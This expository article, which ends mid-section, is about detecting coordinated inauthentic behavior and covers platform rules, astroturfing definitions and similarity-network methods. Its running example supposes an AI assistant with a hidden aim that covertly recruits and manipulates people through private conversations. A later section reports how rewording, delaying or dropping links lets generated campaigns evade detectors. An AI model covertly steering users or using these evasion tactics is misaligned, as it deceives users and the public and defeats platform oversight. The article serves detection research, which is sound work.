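# Detecting AI-orchestrated grassroots movements whose followers are real, persuaded people

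## Coordinated inauthentic behavior and the case that tests it

A covert influence campaign is an organized attempt to shift public opinion or a political outcome by people who hide who they are or what they want. States, political parties, and firms working for clients all run such campaigns. On social media, operators usually open accounts in made-up names and use them to argue the sponsor's case, so readers mistake the posts for the views of their neighbors.

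OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a recent example. Operators who very likely worked from Russia used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with a street address in Israel. The institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the articles the site linked to experts and found 34 were copied from elsewhere online. The site also carried a "sovereignty index" that presented Russia favorably. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian. Other accounts, likely fake, posed as everyday users sharing the institute's work. Most of the posts drew few views, though the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

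Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for networks that use false identities to deceive people about who is behind them. Facebook introduced the term in July 2018, when it took further action against the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization that had used the platform to influence the 2016 US presidential election. Most academic studies have since adopted Facebook's definition, according to the survey *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026). The networks Meta has counted so far targeted at least 135 countries and originated in 81, according to its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Russia was the origin of the most networks, with 53, followed by Iran with 41 and China with 14.

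### Astroturfing and grassroots movements

Astroturfing is a centrally organized campaign made to look like the independent action of ordinary citizens. The word plays on AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass. In 1985 the US senator Lloyd Bentsen received a flood of letters against a plan to raise taxes on alcohol, and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, point out that the story doesn't establish who wrote the letters. The alcohol lobby may have written and mailed them all, or paid others to do so. Or the industry may have drafted letters that real citizens signed and mailed, in which case the signatures were genuine.

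A grassroots movement is collective action by people who join for their own reasons and respond mainly to one another. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) places the coordination in such movements in the middle of a spectrum from unrelated users to centrally run campaigns. Participants in an astroturfing campaign get instructions from the center, so they should post similar things at similar times. Members of a movement pick up cues from their peers, so their messages should spread in a cascade over a longer period and vary more as people adapt what they see.

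This contrast involves both who sets the direction and whether the participants mean what they say. An earlier paper by the same group, *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019), includes both in its definition of astroturfing, in which a campaign is centrally coordinated and its participants "pretend to be ordinary citizens acting independently". The two usually occur together, but they did not in the case of Friends of Glass, which presents itself as a movement of European citizens in favor of glass bottles. A public relations agency working for the bottle manufacturers runs it, and neither its website nor its Facebook page explicitly says so. Alloing and colleagues class the sponsor as deceptive and the supporters as authentic, since the supporters were also deceived.

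### What platforms look for

Platforms search for false identities, for technical links such as shared devices or internet addresses, and for accounts that behave too much alike. Pegum (2024), who heads product work on authenticity at TikTok, describes that platform's criteria in *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour*. Investigators ask whether accounts are working together (for instance because one entity operates them, or because they use the same devices), whether they mislead anyone through fake personas or a concealed location, and whether they are trying to manipulate public debate. To match behavior, investigators look for activity so similar across accounts that the accounts are unlikely to be independent, as Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. So far AI has not defeated these methods. Meta found generative AI in every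 network it describes in its 2026 report, including one with a likely AI-generated persona called Ani, a 25-year-old supposedly living between Berlin and Yerevan, but still identified the networks through behavioral signals, technical indicators and network analysis. Pegum adds that people who authentically campaign together break no rule, whatever their political views.

### Coordination, inauthenticity and harm

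The phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" contains two properties, and most people who use it have a third in mind. Coordination means that several actors pursue something together, or act so alike that chance is a poor explanation. Inauthenticity means that actors misrepresent who they are. Harm is the damage that their actions do, online or off. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, call the three "distinct and orthogonal". Each can occur without the other two:

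- **Coordination alone.** Under the hashtag #allesindenArm (roughly, "get a jab"), German influencers and ordinary users posted personal messages urging others to get vaccinated against Covid-19. Some of them coordinated, quite openly. Schoch and colleagues judged the campaign genuine.
- **Inauthenticity alone.** A dissident posts alone under an invented name to stay out of prison. Mannocci and colleagues cite the participants in the Arab Spring who concealed their identities from government surveillance. Those people were also coordinating, but a solitary one would not be.
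- **Harm alone.** A politician publishes disinformation in their own name. Alloing and colleagues use this case to show that a message can be false without being astroturfing.

Real cases combine coordination, authenticity and harm in different ways. Mannocci and colleagues describe a June 2020 prank in which teenagers on TikTok arranged to book seats at a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and then stayed away, leaving rows of empty seats where the campaign had expected a crowd. The teenagers had coordinated and the rally's organizers felt harmed, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the prank as coordinated inauthentic behavior, because it involved no fake accounts and did not aim to mislead Facebook's users. Hate groups that recruit openly are also coordinated, authentic and harmful. In the reverse case, false voices join a legitimate debate.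 In 2026, OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, likely from China, that generated comments blaming data centers for rising electricity prices, a subject Americans were already debating.

Researchers can detect coordination fairly well, but Cinelli and colleagues report only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic, or harmless from harmful. Some studies avoid the problem by treating any exceptional level of coordination as malicious, which would put a well-organized charity in the same category as a troll farm. To avoid that mistake, a platform needs a reason besides coordination to justify a removal, and at present that reason is usually a false identity.

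### The running example

Every later section uses the following invented case. An AI assistant with a hidden aim talks privately with 100,000 people who already lean toward some cause. As a result, 10,000 more of them act than otherwise would. They write their own posts, sign petitions and attend meetings. There are no fake accounts, no payments and no scripts.

Each of the 10,000 is a persuaded follower, meaning a real person who acts, unpaid and unscripted, on a belief or resolve that an AI created or strengthened. The figure is the number of people now active minus the number who would have acted anyway. If 5,000 of the 100,000 would have acted anyway, 15,000 are now active. All of them can give honest reasons for what they are doing, and neither they nor an observer can reliably tell which of them would have acted without the AI. The hidden aim may belong to the company that runs the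 assistant, to an outsider who has tampered with it, or to the AI itself, and the cause may be a respectable one.

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) sorts known forms of online influence by whether the identities are real and whether the participants write their own words. The paper focuses on cyborg propaganda, its term for real people posting centrally directed, AI-written messages from their own accounts. A commercial platform named LogiVote already generates a unique comment for each user to post, and reporters have confirmed that it has clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. The table compares the case with these known forms and adds a third question, who decides what the group does.

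| Case | Whose identity | Who writes the posts | Who decides what the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet | Invented | Software | The operator |
| Troll farm | Invented | Hired staff | Their employer |
| Cyborg propaganda | Real | An AI | A hidden organizer |
| Grassroots movement | Real | The participants | The participants, responding to one another |
| Running example (invented) | Real | The participants | Possibly the assistant |

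The running example is indistinguishable from a grassroots movement on the two questions that Kunst and colleagues ask. Only the last column separates them, and the answer there is "possibly". Central direction means that one source chooses what a group does and the group changes course when the source changes its choice. Mannocci and colleagues give the botnet as the clear case, since its accounts act on command. They contrast it with the small investors who organized on Reddit in January 2021, without a single authority over them, to drive up the price of GameStop shares. An assistant that talked 10,000 people into activism and then stopped talking to them would be a common source of their resolve, as a bestselling book might be, but it would not be directing them. It would be directing them if it kept talking to them and could switch them from petitions to a boycott when it chose.

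Whether the example counts as astroturfing depends on the definition. Chan (2024), in *Online astroturfing*, reserves the word for cases where someone fakes an impression of widespread support and "in reality only limited support exists". By that definition the example doesn't count, because ten thousand convinced people are real support, however they were convinced. They are also ordinary citizens, not people pretending to be. For Alloing and colleagues, a hidden sponsor behind a genuine public is enough, and the assistant would be that sponsor, as the bottle manufacturers were in the Friends of Glass case.

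Nobody has publicly documented a movement of this kind that an AI ran for its own ends. Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen hostile actors make extensive use of AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The evidence therefore has to come from similar cases, and one of the nearest is a network that Meta traced to France and Spain, and to freelancers likely working for Russian individuals. Its operators ran patriotic advertisements with no political content, built authentic audiences in France and several African countries, and then showed those audiences political posts. About 184,200 accounts followed its Pages. Meta removed 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts. It could do so because fake profiles administered the Pages, whereas the running example has an authentic audience but no fake profiles.

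### The argument that detection fails

The worry that such a movement would be undetectable can be stated as an argument with five premises:

1. Current methods find false identity or improbable similarity.
2. Persuaded followers have true identities and separate devices.
3. Persuaded followers behave no more alike than members of an ordinary movement.
4. An AI can recruit enough of them without fake accounts.
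5. No other observable trace remains.

Therefore an AI could orchestrate a movement of real people and nobody could detect it.

The following sections test these premises. The first three together imply that the methods social platforms now use would miss such a movement if one existed. The fourth implies that such a movement is possible in practice. The conclusion that *nobody* could detect it also requires the fifth, which is by far the most ambitious premise because it covers every kind of evidence that any investigator might hold.

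The platforms' own accounts of their work support the opening premise, though it simplifies them a little. Pegum reports that TikTok broke up a network of 42 accounts targeting German politics whose members coordinated through a messaging service outside TikTok, so investigators already use evidence from outside their own platform. In the running example, the premise about true identities is true by stipulation. A real director might still add some fake accounts for extra volume, and would then be vulnerable to the ordinary detection methods.

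The third premise, which concerns similarity, is less certain. The German vaccination campaign lends it some support, since Schoch and colleagues found that participants posted matching messages about as often as randomly chosen users did. But those participants were taking their cues from one another, while the 10,000 people in the running example have all been talking to the same assistant. Whether that would make what they say or when they act more similar is an open question. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell malicious AI coordination from genuine grassroots activity, which often comes in bursts, and they were writing about swarms of AI-run personas, where investigators can at least look for false accounts.

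The Burke Institute case already gives reason to doubt the claim that no other trace remains. OpenAI reached that campaign through the ChatGPT accounts of the people running it, and could see what they had asked for and in which language. An AI provider, the company that runs a model, can see the conversations that came before the posts a social platform sees. In the running example, all of the persuasion takes place in those conversations.

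## What counts as inauthentic when every account is real

Suppose an AI provider found the conversations in the running example and told Meta which Facebook accounts belonged to the people involved. Meta would still need to identify a rule that someone had broken. It has published more about inauthentic behavior than other large platforms, and it has rewritten its rule on it several times since 2018. Most of the revisions made the rule less likely to cover the running example.

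### How Meta's rule changed

In a short video, Gleicher (2018), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, described coordinated inauthentic behavior as when groups of Pages or people "work together to mislead others about who ..." (quoted in Rogers and Righetti, 2025, *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*). Meta's *Taking Down Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior from Iran*, from October 2018, gives almost the same definition. Neither definition mentions fake accounts. Read literally, the early wording could have covered Friends of Glass, because a sponsor that hid behind willing supporters was misleading people about what it was doing.

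Facebook updated its policy on inauthentic behavior in October 2019. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) wrote that most of what manipulation campaigns post isn't provably false and would be acceptable political speech if authentic audiences shared it. "The real issue" was that the people behind the campaigns concealed which organization was responsible, made it look more popular or trustworthy than it was, or evaded enforcement. That rationale fits a hidden director quite well, but the rule was narrower. Facebook would act against a domestic, non-government campaign when fake accounts were central to it, and would then also remove the authentic accounts directly involved.

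The change log on Meta's current policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, preserves the older texts. Its entries are undated, but some can be dated from outside evidence. The entry that gave inauthentic behavior its own section repeats the language of the October 2019 announcement. That version banned using accounts, Pages, groups or events to mislead people about things such as the popularity or source of content and the purpose of a community. Real accounts could break this general rule, because only the more serious offense, coordinated inauthentic behavior, required fake ones.

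The general rule was still in force in 2022. It appears in the log beside a clause about governments that deny using force, and Open Terms Archive's *Facebook bans States from denying the use of violence in an invasion* (2022) dates that clause to April 28, 2022. Rogers and Righetti also trace the phrase "adversarial threat actors" to 2022, when it replaced "people or organizations" as the description of who commits the offense. They argue that this narrowing allows many highly coordinated networks to stay on Facebook, because Meta doesn't regard the people running them as adversaries.

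Two later revisions matter most for persuaded followers. One confined the general rule to "inauthentic Meta assets", so a real person's account could no longer break it merely by misleading people. The other removed the bans on deceiving users about an asset's purpose, its popularity, or who owns or controls it. It kept a ban on using inauthentic assets to deceive people about "the identity, or origin" of an audience or of the entity the assets represent. The coordinated offense now requires false identities to be "central to the operation". Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) already defines the offense by false identities, which suggests that Meta had made this change by then. But the same revision also widened the rule by dropping the requirement that Meta show an operation primarily seeks to manipulate public debate.

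Meta has also given up a milder penalty, its *Inauthentic sharing* guideline, under which it reduced the reach of posts when "multiple, seemingly disparate entities" pushed the same content at high rates. Meta stopped applying the guideline to high-frequency link posts and posts to groups in December 2023, according to the change log for its *Content Distribution Guidelines*. It dropped the guideline entirely in July 2025, along with another on posts showing suspicious virality. Meta's *Inauthentic behavior* standard for ads still bars advertisers from deceiving users about popularity or purpose, but that ban also applies only to inauthentic assets.

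The running example breaks none of these rules, including the early ones. Gleicher's 2018 wording covers people who work together to mislead, and the 10,000 followers aren't trying to mislead anybody. The 2019 text requires someone who uses Facebook accounts to deceive. The followers deceive no one, and the assistant deceives people without using Facebook accounts. A director who added fake accounts would expose those accounts to removal, though probably not the movement. The current policy allows Meta to remove the violators and leave in place authentic communities that they "co-opt" or "target", as long as those communities took no part in the violation.

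In 2025 Meta removed 67 Facebook accounts, 70 Pages and 2 groups that local freelancers ran across sub-Saharan Africa, likely for individuals in Russia. About 621,400 accounts followed the Pages. The freelancers worked as social media managers and used their own authentic accounts, and Meta believed they did not know the campaign's true sponsor. It removed them anyway because they had tried to evade its detection of political ads and had used fake accounts to return after earlier removals. Their Pages also posed as local news outlets. Persuaded followers who post under their own names would not give Meta such grounds for removal.

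Other platforms' rules are less helpful. TikTok exempts authentic campaigning, according to Pegum, and that exemption would probably cover the followers. Rogers and Righetti, drawing on an analysis by the nonprofit EU DisinfoLab, report that YouTube and X do not define coordinated inauthentic behavior well, and that European law largely leaves its detection to the platforms. When X was still Twitter, it kept a public archive of "state-backed information operations" but did not use the term in its rules, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *How Social Media Platforms' Community Standards Address Influence Operations* (2021).

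### Coordinated social harm

Meta once wrote a policy specifically for networks of real users, after the Stop the Steal campaign disputed Donald Trump's defeat in the 2020 US presidential election and preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. A leaked internal report found that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm", according to Arab News. According to the account of that report in Columbia Journalism Review's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior*, the company's focus on fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people who were plotting an insurrection.

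In September 2021, Facebook announced a protocol against coordinated social harm. Gleicher wrote in *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* that this involves networks of mostly authentic users who organize to break Facebook's rules systematically and cause harm on or off the platform. He argued that such a group can do far more damage than any single post or account within it, so the company needed to be able to act against the core of the network. It could reduce the reach of the group's content or disable accounts, Pages and groups. According to Telangana Today, Gleicher told reporters the protocol was for groups in "in-between spaces", which neither the inauthenticity rules nor the rules on dangerous organizations covered.

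The first target was a network linked to Querdenken, a German movement against Covid-19 restrictions. Its members used authentic accounts and duplicates (extra accounts belonging to the same person) to spread health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence. Facebook had already acted repeatedly against their posts. Culliford of Reuters reported that it then removed fewer than 150 Facebook and Instagram accounts, Pages and groups and blocked links to the network's websites. It did not ban the movement or all of its content. Opposing the restrictions broke no rule, so the case depended on the repeated violations.

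The policy would not apply to the running example, because signing petitions and attending meetings violate no rules. If the assistant had instead persuaded its followers to harass doctors, Facebook could have acted against the movement for the harassment. It could have done the same to a movement with no hidden director, since the policy doesn't depend on who started a movement or why.

Meta may have abandoned the protocol, or it may still apply it without publishing the results. In April 2022, Meta (2022) announced that it had removed a "coordinated violating network" in the Philippines whose members claimed to have knocked websites offline. A company official told Rappler (2022) that the members relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts. That August, Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) listed more such networks in Greece, India and South Africa. Meta's August 2026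 report has chapters on scams, coordinated inauthentic behavior, terrorist organizations and surveillance companies, but none on coordinated social harm.

Meta's rule against false complaints has narrowed in the same way as the general one. In December 2021, Meta (2021) reported removing a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds or thousands of false complaints against critics of the government, mostly from authentic and duplicate accounts. The current policy forbids such complaints only when they involve inauthentic assets.

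### False identity, false authorship and false independence

People call a campaign inauthentic for at least three reasons. The speakers may not be who they say they are (false identity). They may present someone else's words as their own (false authorship). Or their views may appear to have arisen separately while someone conceals their shared source (false independence).

Meta's rule now covers almost only false identity. Its former bans on deceiving people about popularity and control came closer to covering false independence, which Kunst and colleagues make central to their account of cyborg propaganda. The audience of such a campaign knows the speakers are human but is wrong about where the opinion came from and how many people reached it independently.

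Ordinary cases help separate the three. A preacher tells a congregation that a bill is unjust, and 200 of them write to their representative in their own words. The letters have a common source, but nobody conceals it, and anyone who asks a letter writer or attends the church can find out. A union emails its members a list of arguments about a pay dispute and asks them to post. If the members write their own posts and mention the union, readers can take its role into account. If the union tells them to keep its role quiet, the posts falsely appear independent, even though the members wrote every word themselves.

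A supplied script differs from both because the speaker didn't write it. False authorship alone is usually minor, since politicians deliver speeches that others wrote and people who sign a petition rarely drafted it. A script becomes more troubling when readers mistake fifty versions of it for fifty separate judgments, and then the main problem is again false independence.

| Case | False identity | False authorship | False independence |
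|---|---|---|---|
| Sermon, followed by letters in the writers' own words | No | No | No |
| Union mailing, with the union's role open | No | No | No |
| Union mailing, with the union's role concealed | No | No | Yes |
| Script from an undisclosed organizer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Running example | No | No | Yes, because the assistant's aim is hidden |

False independence also occurs among real people without any AI. Rogers and Righetti report that before Germany's 2021 election, the same few people ran several apparently separate Facebook fan groups for the far-right party AfD. Those groups were linked to others with no visible tie to a party, and an AfD politician helped administer one of the largest of these. The members may well have been sincere, but someone who came across several of the groups would have had reason to think more people were organizing independently than really were.

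The followers in the running example know that they have been talking to an AI, and some would readily admit it. They don't know that it was pursuing an aim. Unlike members of a congregation, who can see who else is in the church, they also don't know that it was having similar conversations with 100,000 people. A follower who tells friends "I talked this through with an assistant" is being honest, but the friends still can't tell that the same AI persuaded many others.

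### How an audience can be deceived when nobody lies

When many people support a proposal, others treat the number as evidence that the proposal has merit and wide backing. That inference is reasonable if the supporters formed their views more or less separately. If a hidden director influenced them all, the audience counts one influence many times. By deliberately concealing that influence, the director deceives the audience, even if every supporter is sincere.

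Support for a proposal is much stronger evidence that it is good when the supporters reach their views independently. Suppose people are twice as likely to speak up for a proposal if it is good as they are if it is bad. If ten people reach their views separately and all speak up, their support multiplies the odds that the proposal is good by 2^10, or 1,024. If all ten repeat one source that is no more reliable than any one of them, their support only doubles the odds. An observer who mistakes the second situation for the first overstates the evidence by a factor of 512.

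Persuaded followers are somewhere in between, because each of them could have rejected the argument, as most people in the running example did. If 5,000 of the 100,000 would have acted anyway, the assistant persuaded 10,000 of the other 95,000. If good causes win over a larger share of listeners than bad ones do, an observer can still learn something about the merits of the cause from the size of the movement, but would need to know how many people the assistant had approached.

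A legislator would also overestimate public support. Suppose the 100,000 are all the cause's sympathizers. Without the assistant, one in twenty would have been active. A legislator who is used to that ratio and now sees 15,000 active people will infer that 300,000 sympathize, three times the true number. The legislator should still listen to the 15,000, who are real constituents and sincerely hold the view, but would be wrong about how many silent sympathizers they represent.

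Responsibility for the deception depends on where the assistant's aim came from. If the company gave the assistant its aim, or an outsider tampered with it, there is a person to blame. If the AI acquired the aim by itself, it is much less clear that anyone is to blame for deceiving the audience, although the company might be at fault for failing to check. If there is no aim at all, the last step of the argument fails. An assistant might argue one side of an issue better because of quirks in its training, and the audience would still overcount, but nobody would have concealed anything.

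### Every movement has common sources

One objection is that if a shared source made a movement inauthentic, no movement would be authentic. People in every movement form their views by reading the same newspapers, hearing the same speakers and copying one another.

The objection is right about shared sources, but the complaint is about concealment. Opponents of a book can read it and reply to it, and a skeptical legislator can discover that most of the people writing in have read it. Private conversations with an assistant don't allow this, because each one is different, outsiders can't read them, and the participants can't tell that they are part of a pattern. The objection does show that independence is a matter of degree. A movement can have a wealthy donor its members have never heard of and still be mostly the members' own work. Finding a hidden source therefore isn't enough to establish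 how much of the movement it accounts for.

A second objection is that coordination helps the participants, who use the coordinator at least as much as the coordinator uses them. Kunst and colleagues set out this objection at length before arguing against it. On this view, local activists who oppose a company's plans may reach almost nobody by posting separately, because advertisers, influencers and outrage crowd them out. By acting together they can be heard, much as workers gain from a union. People who know what they think but write poorly can use an AI to state their case. In a police state, a tool that releases thousands of messages at once also protects dissidents who would otherwise have to speak first and alone.

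Kunst and colleagues reply that the case for empowerment holds only under four conditions, all of which have to be met at once:

- **Contestability.** Poor and scattered groups can use the same tools on much the same terms as rich ones.
- **Transparency of the directive.** Participants can find out who is behind an instruction, who pays for it and what it is meant to achieve before they act on it.
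- **Modifiability.** Participants can change the content substantially, so that they are its co-authors.
- **Accountability.** The operator is identifiable and has the same disclosure duties as other political actors who spend as much.

They conclude that commercial cyborg propaganda fails all four. Part of their evidence is the vendors' marketing material, which they treat as showing what the companies say their products can do. This is better evidence of how the products are designed than of how customers use them.

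The running example does only slightly better. It passes on modifiability because the followers write everything themselves, but it fails on transparency because the aim is hidden. It probably also fails on contestability. A rival group could ask the same assistant for help with its own posts, but couldn't have it quietly recruit for the group in 100,000 conversations. Accountability depends on who the director is, since the company that runs the assistant is easy to identify but an outsider who has tampered with it is not.

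One weakness of the conditions is that the dissidents' tool would fail them too, since an operator in a police state who met the accountability condition would go to prison. The conditions therefore work best as a standard for countries where organizers can safely identify themselves. In those countries, they answer the objection about weak voices, because an open campaign can give its supporters nearly all the benefits of coordination without deceiving anyone.

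### Whether honest argument would be objectionable

Apart from the complaint about what the audience believes, the followers might have a complaint of their own if they were manipulated rather than persuaded. Persuasion here means giving people reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation means getting around their judgment, for instance by frightening them, flattering them, or exploiting trust they would withdraw if they knew more.

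Some researchers think manipulation should replace inauthenticity as the test. In *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) study the "orchestrated activity of multiple accounts to increase content visibility and deceive audiences", a definition that doesn't require fake accounts. According to the research notes *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, they reason that deception is only suspect while manipulative intent is the real problem, and that inauthenticity is a poor test on platforms where people legitimately use pseudonyms. Such a definition could include the running example if the assistant orchestrated the followers' activity and meant to deceive the public. Investigators would also have to prove intent, which is harder than proving that a profile is fake.

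An assistant could manipulate people without saying anything false, by leaving out the best counterarguments to a cause because it wants recruits. A doorstep campaigner does the same, but householders allow for it because they know the campaigner is there to campaign. People who consult an assistant generally expect advice, so they don't allow for it. One way to test for this manipulation is to ask whether people would still have joined if the assistant had said at the start that it was recruiting for the cause. Some of the 10,000 would have joined anyway and have little to complain about, but those who would have walked away were manipulated by the omission.

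If the assistant has no hidden aim, says openly that it favors the cause, gives sound reasons, presents the other side fairly and tells users that it is making the same case to everyone, the people who join have no grounds for complaint. This is how citizens are supposed to change their minds. The audience can allow for the common source because it is public. The remaining worry is about power. A single speaker would be arguing privately with 100,000 people and fitting its case to each of them, which no newspaper or party has been able to do. Someone could reasonably want limits on that power, but the reason would not be authenticity, since it would apply just as strongly if every follower began each post by saying that an AI had convinced them.

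## How platforms and researchers measure coordination

Researchers outside a platform can't see who controls an account, so they start with what accounts do in public. They look for accounts that do the same things more often than chance would explain, and connect them in a similarity network, a graph whose points are accounts and whose lines join accounts that behave alike. The way researchers build the graph determines whether the followers in the running example would appear in it.

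### Building a similarity network

Cinelli and colleagues built one from Twitter posts about the 2019 British general election. They began with 11.3 million tweets by almost 1.2 million users, and followed much the same steps as other work of this kind:

1. Choose a trace, meaning an action that leaves a public record. They used retweets. Other studies use identical text, links, hashtags or the time of posting.
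2. Represent each account as a weighted list of the items it shared, in this case the tweets it had retweeted.
3. Compute how similar each pair of lists is.
4. Keep only the strongest links. They kept the top 1% and treated the accounts at either end as coordinated.
5. Examine the clusters that remain, to find out who the accounts are and what they promote.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine. If aᵢ is the weight of item i in account A's list (zero if A never shared it) and bᵢ is its weight in B's list, then:

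cos(A, B) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

If no weight is negative, the result runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (the same items in the same proportions). Suppose every item has a weight of 1 and each account shares 10 items. The denominator is then √10 ×√10, or 10. Two accounts with 8 items in common score 8/10, or 0.8, and two with 1 item in common score 0.1. Two followers in the running example who write everything themselves and repost nobody may have no items in common and so score 0.

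Equal weights would exaggerate the importance of popular items, since two strangers may both repost a famous footballer. Cinelli and colleagues therefore used TF-IDF, a weighting scheme from text search that reduces an item's weight as more accounts share it. In a common version, the weight is the logarithm of the total number of accounts divided by the number that shared the item. With a million accounts and base-10 logarithms, an item shared by 100,000 accounts gets a weight of 1, and an item shared by 10 gets a weight of 5. Suppose two accounts again share 10 items each and have one in common. If the item on both lists is rare and the other nine on each list are popular, the cosine is 25/34, or about 0.74. If the item on both lists is popular and the other nine are rare, the cosine is 1/226, or less than 0.01.

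The choice of threshold matters just as much. A rule that keeps the top 1% of links always flags some accounts, even if the data contain no campaign. A fixed rule, such as "the same text within one minute", may flag none, but researchers have to decide in advance what counts as suspicious, and an operator who learns the rule can stay just outside it.

### What infrastructure signals add

Two accounts can share none of the same content and still belong to one person who logs in to both from the same phone. Platforms can detect this because they record the device and internet address used for each login. These records also distinguish a campaign from a crowd better than shared content does, because people who agree often repost the same articles but rarely share a phone. A family, an office or a university can put many different people behind one internet address, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

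Researchers outside the platforms don't have login records or other private account data. When Twitter disclosed campaigns, it mentioned internet addresses and other data that only it could see, along with information from industry partners and law enforcement. But according to Schoch and colleagues, it did not reveal its exact methods because operators could have used them to avoid detection. Publishing login records would also expose where ordinary users live and work. Academics who study coordination therefore rely mostly on public behavior, and their results understate what a platform could detect among the same accounts.

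### Results on campaigns that Twitter disclosed

In 2022, Schoch and colleagues tested a simple version of the method on 46 campaigns. Twitter had disclosed 45 of them by February 2021. The other, which Twitter had missed, was the South Korean secret service's attempt to influence the country's 2012 elections. The researchers fully analyzed the 33 campaigns with at least 50,000 tweets.

Their rule linked two accounts if they posted the same message within one minute of each other, or if they retweeted the same message within one minute of each other at least ten times. Any account with such a link counted as detected. On average, the rule caught 74% of the accounts in a campaign. Real users rarely type the same sentence in the same minute, but hired staff have reasons to copy and paste, which the next section covers.

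A detection rule that catches 74% of campaign accounts is useful only if it rarely flags anyone else. For a handful of campaigns, the researchers collected ordinary users from the target country who tweeted about as often as the campaign's accounts. They also drew a stricter sample of users who used the same hashtags on the same days. For the Russian campaign aimed at the United States, the rule caught over 80% of the campaign's accounts and wrongly flagged about 1% of the comparison users. False positives rose only when the researchers allowed much more time between matching posts.

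The German vaccination campaign was a harder test because some of its participants really were coordinating. They still matched each other's posts and retweets no more than random users did, but they were writing personal messages. If a charity asked supporters to paste a prepared text at noon, their posts would produce many matches within a minute. The result therefore applies only to movements whose members write their own messages, as the followers in the running example do.

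The researchers also considered linking accounts that retweeted one another, but rejected this method because it produced the most false positives. Anyone can independently decide to retweet something interesting. They warned that such links could include "genuine converts of the campaign", or people it had persuaded. They counted converts as errors because they were looking for the campaign's own staff. In the running example, the movement consists entirely of converts and has no staff accounts.

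One weakness of the test is that Twitter may have found these campaigns with similar methods, in which case the test partly measured agreement with Twitter. Schoch and colleagues offer two replies. First, Twitter released accounts from an Iranian campaign in batches months apart, even though accounts in different batches had been posting the same messages together, so it probably wasn't relying on the same signal. Second, the South Korean account names came from the laptops of secret service agents. Another weakness is that most users in a random sample don't know each other, so a false positive rate of 1% among them may be a poor guide to the rate inside a close-knit group of activists.

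### Campaigns that vary their wording

An operator with a language model can reword every post at almost no cost. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) measured how much this helps on Telegram, where channels broadcast posts to subscribers and often forward one another's messages. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They had an AI model write campaigns around invented stories, such as one about a fictitious relief group diverting aid convoys, and inserted them into a copy of the real data without posting anything on Telegram. Because they had made the campaigns, they knew exactly which channels took part, which is rarely possible with real campaigns.

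Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Every channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus either one or four posts that pushed the story. The researchers varied the wording, language, timing and use of links across 20 configurations, and generated each configuration three times. The table gives the results as AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel above a randomly chosen genuine one. AUC is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

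| What the detector matches | Where it works | AUC | Where it weakens or fails | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Copied posts | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the post | 0.36–0.53 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts with a shared link | 1.00 | Posts without one | Near chance |
| Posting in the same two minutes | All channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
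| Overlapping words | Reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague stories without such names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | Four story posts a day | 1.00 | One story post a day, vague story | 0.87–0.94 |

Rewording posts defeated the detector that compared wording, delaying them defeated the one that compared timing, and dropping the link defeated the one that compared links. The detector that compared meaning was much harder to defeat. It uses a model that turns each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Posts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, even when one is in English and the other in Russian. The detector counts two posts as a match if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 and the posts appeared within six hours of each other.

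Antonakaki and Ioannidis scored each pair of channels by dividing the number of matches between their posts by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts each channel had published. Two channels with 200 posts each and 20 matches would score 0.1, while two news channels with 5,000 posts each and 100 matches would score 0.02. Without this correction, large news channels ranked above the campaigns, because outlets covering the same events publish many similar posts.

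The detector performed poorly in practice on quiet campaigns, despite an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94. An analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one that belonged to the campaign. The others were genuine channels that resembled each other more than the campaign's channels did. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of genuine channels as well. For the campaigns with four story posts a day, it had to flag at most 0.3% of genuine channels to catch the same share.

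These campaigns were simpler than real ones in some ways. Their channels had only two weeks of history, whereas real operations often use older accounts, and the operators did not adapt when caught. The study also covers broadcast channels that post many times a day, so its error rates may not apply to individuals who post occasionally.

#### Influenced channels in a simulation

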